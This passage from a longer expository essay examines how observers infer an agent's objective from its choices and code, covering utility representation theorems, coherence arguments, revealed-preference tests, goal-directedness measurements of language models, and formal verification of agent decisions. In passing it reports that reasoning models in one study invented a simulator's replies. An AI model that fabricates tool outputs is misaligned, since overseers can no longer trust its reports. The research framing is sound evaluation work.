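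This saves work for Arthur but not for Merlin, who may need an enormous amount of computation. An agent that can't work out whether a better option exists can't use the method to prove that none does. Arthur also needs an exact formula for what counts as a better option, which a company planning its next year does not have.

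## What code and observed choices reveal about an agent's objective

Proofs of optimality start from an exactly stated objective. But someone using an agent that others built or trained may not know its objective. They can watch its choices and sometimes read its program. Either kind of evidence can rule out some objectives, but it rarely leaves only one.

### Utility functions that describe an agent from outside

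An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when preferences over finitely many options meet these two conditions, an observer can rank the options and number the ranks so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. Such results are called representation theorems.

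These numbers show only the order of the options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained more informative ones in 1944 by considering lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that offers Cardiff with probability 0.75 and otherwise Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if preferences over lotteries meet a few further conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

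An agent can choose as if it were maximising a function without calculating one. Suppose a program chooses between any two of the projects A, B, C and D by funding whichever comes first in the alphabet. Its preferences are complete and transitive, so an observer can describe it as maximising a function that gives A a value of 4, B 3, C 2 and D 1. But the program only compares letters, and it would make the same choices if every project were worthless.

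In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Wedgwood distinguishes two ways of interpreting a utility function. Formalists treat it as just another way to describe how the agent ranks its options, while realists take it to measure how strongly the agent prefers some options to others, which is a fact about the agent's mind. A representation theorem applied to observed choices supports only the formalist interpretation. An observer also can't confirm all the theorem's conditions from behaviour. Wedgwood points out that the proofs of a unique utility function require preferences over infinitely many prospects, whereas any record of choices is finite.

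### Whether every agent maximises something

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that an observer can describe any behaviour at all as perfect maximisation. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that always twitches earns 1 at every step, or 10 over ten steps. Doing anything else even once lowers the total to at most 9, so always twitching is the best policy under this function.

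Shah was answering the argument that an AI much more intelligent than people will look to them like a maximiser of expected utility, because they will be unable to catch it in an inconsistency, and that such maximisers are dangerous. He replied that the danger comes from agents that pursue goals, and that an agent can count as a maximiser without pursuing any. He did not dispute the separate claim that people are likely to build agents with goals. One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that his argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

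Shah's construction works only if the utility function can depend on the whole history. Suppose utility depends only on what the agent has at the end, and more money is better. An agent trades an apple for a banana and the banana for a cherry, then pays a penny to exchange the cherry for the original apple. It ends with the same apple and a penny less, so no utility function that meets these conditions can make the three trades its best choice. A function over histories can, because it can assign a high value to the trading itself.

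That explanation is not always far-fetched. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, compares it to buying a round-trip airline ticket. The passenger pays to end up where they started but doesn't feel cheated, because they wanted the trip.

An observer therefore needs a reason to exclude functions over histories, and the agent's training could provide one. If developers reward an agent for its results, a policy of trading in circles scores badly, and training will tend to remove it. This is a good reason to expect an agent that pursues outcomes, but it comes from the training, not from a representation theorem. Grace argues that consistency still pushes agents somewhat towards pursuing outcomes. An agent that already cares about outcomes gets less of what it wants when its preferences conflict, so it has a reason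 to remove the conflict, whereas the twitching robot does not.

An observer can also restrict the functions by preferring simple ones. Shah's function contains a complete copy of the policy, so an observer can't write it down without already knowing what the agent will do in every situation. "Reach the exit quickly" is much shorter, and an observer can use it to predict how a robot will move through buildings where nobody has watched it. If those predictions keep proving correct, the observer has learned something that Shah's function could not provide.

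### Afriat's test

Economists have a precise test for one restricted class of utility functions, those that always favour more of every good. Suppose a buyer has 10 to spend. When good 1 costs 1 and good 2 costs 2, the buyer takes five of good 2. When the prices are swapped, the buyer takes five of good 1.

On the first occasion, five units of good 1 would have cost only 5, leaving the buyer enough money for two and a half units of good 2 as well. Choosing five units of good 2 instead shows that the buyer prefers them to five units of good 1 alone. By the same reasoning, the second choice shows that the buyer prefers five units of good 1 to five units of good 2. No utility function that always increases with the quantity of each good fits both choices.

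The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test any finite record of purchases. Let xₜ be the goods bought on occasion t and pₜ the prices. If the goods xₛ would have cost no more at those prices, the buyer has revealed that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ. If they would have cost less, xₜ is strictly better. The record fails if a chain of such comparisons returns to its starting point and includes at least one strict comparison. Afriat proved that every other record fits some utility function that always favours more. His proof finds numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions,

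Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here Uₜ is the utility of purchase t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer at the time. The utility of any bundle x is the lowest value of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases. A computer can run the test quickly, since 1,000 purchases give only about a million pairs to compare.

Passing the test does not identify the buyer's objective. Suppose another buyer with 10 to spend always takes ten of the cheaper good. This buyer could be maximising the total number of items or the sum of the squares of the two quantities. The two objectives rank six of each good and ten of one differently, but six of each costs 18 at these prices, so the buyer never faces that choice.

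A rational buyer may fail the test because their tastes changed between purchases, so an observer might want to know how badly a record fails. One measure is the smallest number of purchases to discard so that the rest are consistent, which is one in the example above. In *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, Boodaghians and Vetta (2015) found a fast method for computing this number in markets with two goods, but proved that the problem is NP-complete (one of the hardest in NP) for three goods.

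Testing more specific assumptions can also be hard. Economists often study supermarket purchases without considering what people spend elsewhere, which assumes that preferences among groceries are separable from other preferences. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, proved that checking this assumption against a record of purchases is NP-hard. Inferring an agent's objective can therefore be computationally hard, as maximising one can be.

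Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman asked in 2011 whether purchases could show that a consumer was solving a computationally hard problem. They proved that if a finite record of purchases fits any utility function of the usual kind, it also fits one that the consumer could maximise quickly. This holds even for goods sold only in whole units, where maximisation can be NP-hard. Such a record therefore can't show that the consumer solved a hard problem. But the consumer's real objective may still be hard to maximise, and the easy function may wrongly predict what they will buy at new prices.

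### A limited search or a different objective

The agent that funded A and B, worth 17, aimed for the highest total value but missed B and C, worth 18. An observer who sees only the choice could conclude instead that the agent perfectly maximises a different objective, which also values each unit of unspent money at 1.5. A and B cost 9 and leave one unit unspent, so they are worth 17 + 1.5 = 18.5 under this objective. B and C use the whole budget and are still worth 18, and every other affordable set is worth less.

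Changing the options can help tell the two explanations apart. If the observer offers only the two sets, A and B or B and C, the agent doesn't need to search. An agent that wants the highest total value should now take B and C, while one that likes to keep money should still take A and B. The observer could also give the agent more time with the original list. If it switches to B and C, limited search becomes the more likely explanation. The first test works only if the agent evaluates both sets correctly, and the second only if it uses the extra time to search.

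An observer has to assume something about which options the agent considered, because any choice fits any objective if the agent may have overlooked every option except the one it took. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. An agent that perfectly maximises an objective behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises its opposite, and the second description is hardly more complicated than the first.

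*Revealed Attention* (Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay, 2012) makes a weaker assumption, that removing an option the agent had not noticed does not change which other options it notices. Suppose a traveller picks hotel X from a list of X, Y and Z, but picks Y after Z is removed. A perfect maximiser with fixed preferences and no ties would still pick X. Under the paper's assumption, the traveller must have noticed Z the first time, because removing it changed their choice. They chose X anyway, so they prefer X to Z. An observer still can't tell whether they prefer X to Y, because they may have overlooked X the second time.

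Mistaken beliefs cause the same difficulty as a limited search. A robot that walks into a dead end may have a poor map or may want to be there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on what an observer can infer when the agent's model of the world differs from the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that an observer who can design the agent's surroundings can in principle identify its goal. But this requires strong assumptions, including that the agent maximises perfectly, and they doubt that these hold for language models.

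### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people may attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can move left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The researchers construct a model mouse for every possible rate of reaching the cheese, making its behaviour as random as that rate allows. These models follow the same exponential formula as the limited agent of Ortega and colleagues when that agent's prior treats all options equally. The score is how much better the best-fitting model predicts the real mouse's behaviour than random guessing does.

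For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. The score doesn't separate ability from motivation, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell may score 0.19 even if it badly wants the cheese.

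Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing each model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. In another task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors in that task to simulate how high a tower it could build if it measured equally carefully when building. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's actual towers 16, the model's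 score is 0.5.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

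The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But it measures only how much a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that takes few measurements may be pursuing another goal it acquired in training, such as finishing quickly. The method also assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. The tests left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the simulator's replies.

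Arghal and colleagues studied both the internals and the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. They had it navigate grids towards a goal square and counted how many of its moves lay on a shortest route. The share was 97 per cent on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

When the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suggest that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who watched only the runs with a door could not have discovered this attraction.

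They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly before the model began to reason. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, although some matches would occur by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal. But the real grid explained about 87 per cent of all the model's moves, compared with 82.5 per cent for the reconstructed one. Changing the internal activity in a single layer where the probes had read it did not change the model's moves. The probes therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in that form.

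In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, every movement leads to the black hole equally well. If there are two mice, one may move away from the cheese to bluff the other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a particular model fits the system.

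This criticism is strong against a single number for how goal-directed an agent is in general, but weaker against comparisons between stated goals. If a mouse comes to a place where there is cheese, an experimenter can replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still comes. Each test can exclude some goals, but there are too many possible goals to list, so the experimenter has to guess which are worth testing.

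### What Rice's theorem rules out

When an agent's behaviour leaves its objective uncertain, its program may reveal more, but there are limits to what an observer can learn this way. One limit follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, known as Rice's theorem. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

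For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program always outputs the best affordable set of projects. For any program Q, someone could write a new program that runs Q, ignores its result, then compares all sixteen sets and outputs the best affordable one. The new program outputs that set if and only if Q finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

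The theorem does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. Exhaustive maximisers, for example, are easy to verify, though often too slow to use. Suppose a program goes through the sets one by one and stores the best so far. After k sets, the stored set is worth at least as much as each of them. This is true after the first set, and each further comparison keeps it true, so at the end the stored set is the best. The same proof works for four projects or sixty, although with sixty the program would take far too long to run.

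Designers can also avoid Rice's theorem by writing programs in a restricted form, for example with a limited number of states, or by letting the checker return "don't know". They then use only programs that pass the check. An agent with a built-in proof check is one example of a program designed to be easy to verify.

Many current agents do not have this form. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts programs that execute a policy with agents that generate one. For example, a program that keeps servers running compares their actual state with the desired one and applies corrections that its developer wrote in advance. An agent built on a language model receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action while it runs. Its code is a short loop that calls a network with billions of learned numbers, and the loop reveals little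 about what the agent will try to achieve.

### Proofs about an agent's choices

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verify agents whose beliefs and goals appear explicitly in the program. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016), they divide a system such as an unmanned aircraft or a satellite into ordinary control software, which handles continuous movement, and a separate agent, which makes the larger decisions. The agent's program lists its beliefs and goals, and contains plans that it may adopt when it has certain beliefs.

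They check the agent by model checking, in which a computer explores every state that a program can reach. The sensors might report anything, so the model checker tries every combination of beliefs that they could supply. With 20 yes-or-no beliefs there are about a million combinations at any one moment, so the method depends on keeping the decision-making part small. It can then establish a property such as

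always: if the agent chooses a, it does not believe that a is unsafe

This differs from proving that the outcome is safe:

always: if the agent chooses a, then a is safe

Suppose an agent must land an aircraft in a field, and its camera misses a fence. The agent lands and hits the fence, but it has not violated the first property because it did not believe the landing was unsafe. If one field in 50 has a fence and the camera misses one fence in 100, the agent will choose a field with an undetected fence about once in 5,000 attempts, and the proof will still be valid.

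The second property follows from the first only if the agent believes an action is unsafe whenever it is. The model checker can't establish this, because the accuracy of the agent's beliefs depends on the camera and the world. The first property also permits an agent to act without looking, since an agent with no beliefs about a field doesn't believe the field is unsafe. A designer can prevent this by requiring the agent to believe an action is safe before choosing it, but that belief can also be false.

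Dennis and Fisher deliberately accept this limit. Nobody can model the real world completely, but a designer can establish that the agent never knowingly chooses an unsafe action. For this question, a proof from code is much stronger evidence than observation. Someone who watches the aircraft hit the fence can't tell whether the agent had a false belief or correctly believed the landing was unsafe and landed anyway. Verifying the program rules out the second explanation.

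The proof works because the belief is an item in the program that the model checker can read. A neural network has no such item, so an engineer would first have to find out how it represents "unsafe". The probes of Arghal and colleagues are an early attempt to read such representations, for walls and goal squares, and they still misidentify at least a quarter of the squares on average.
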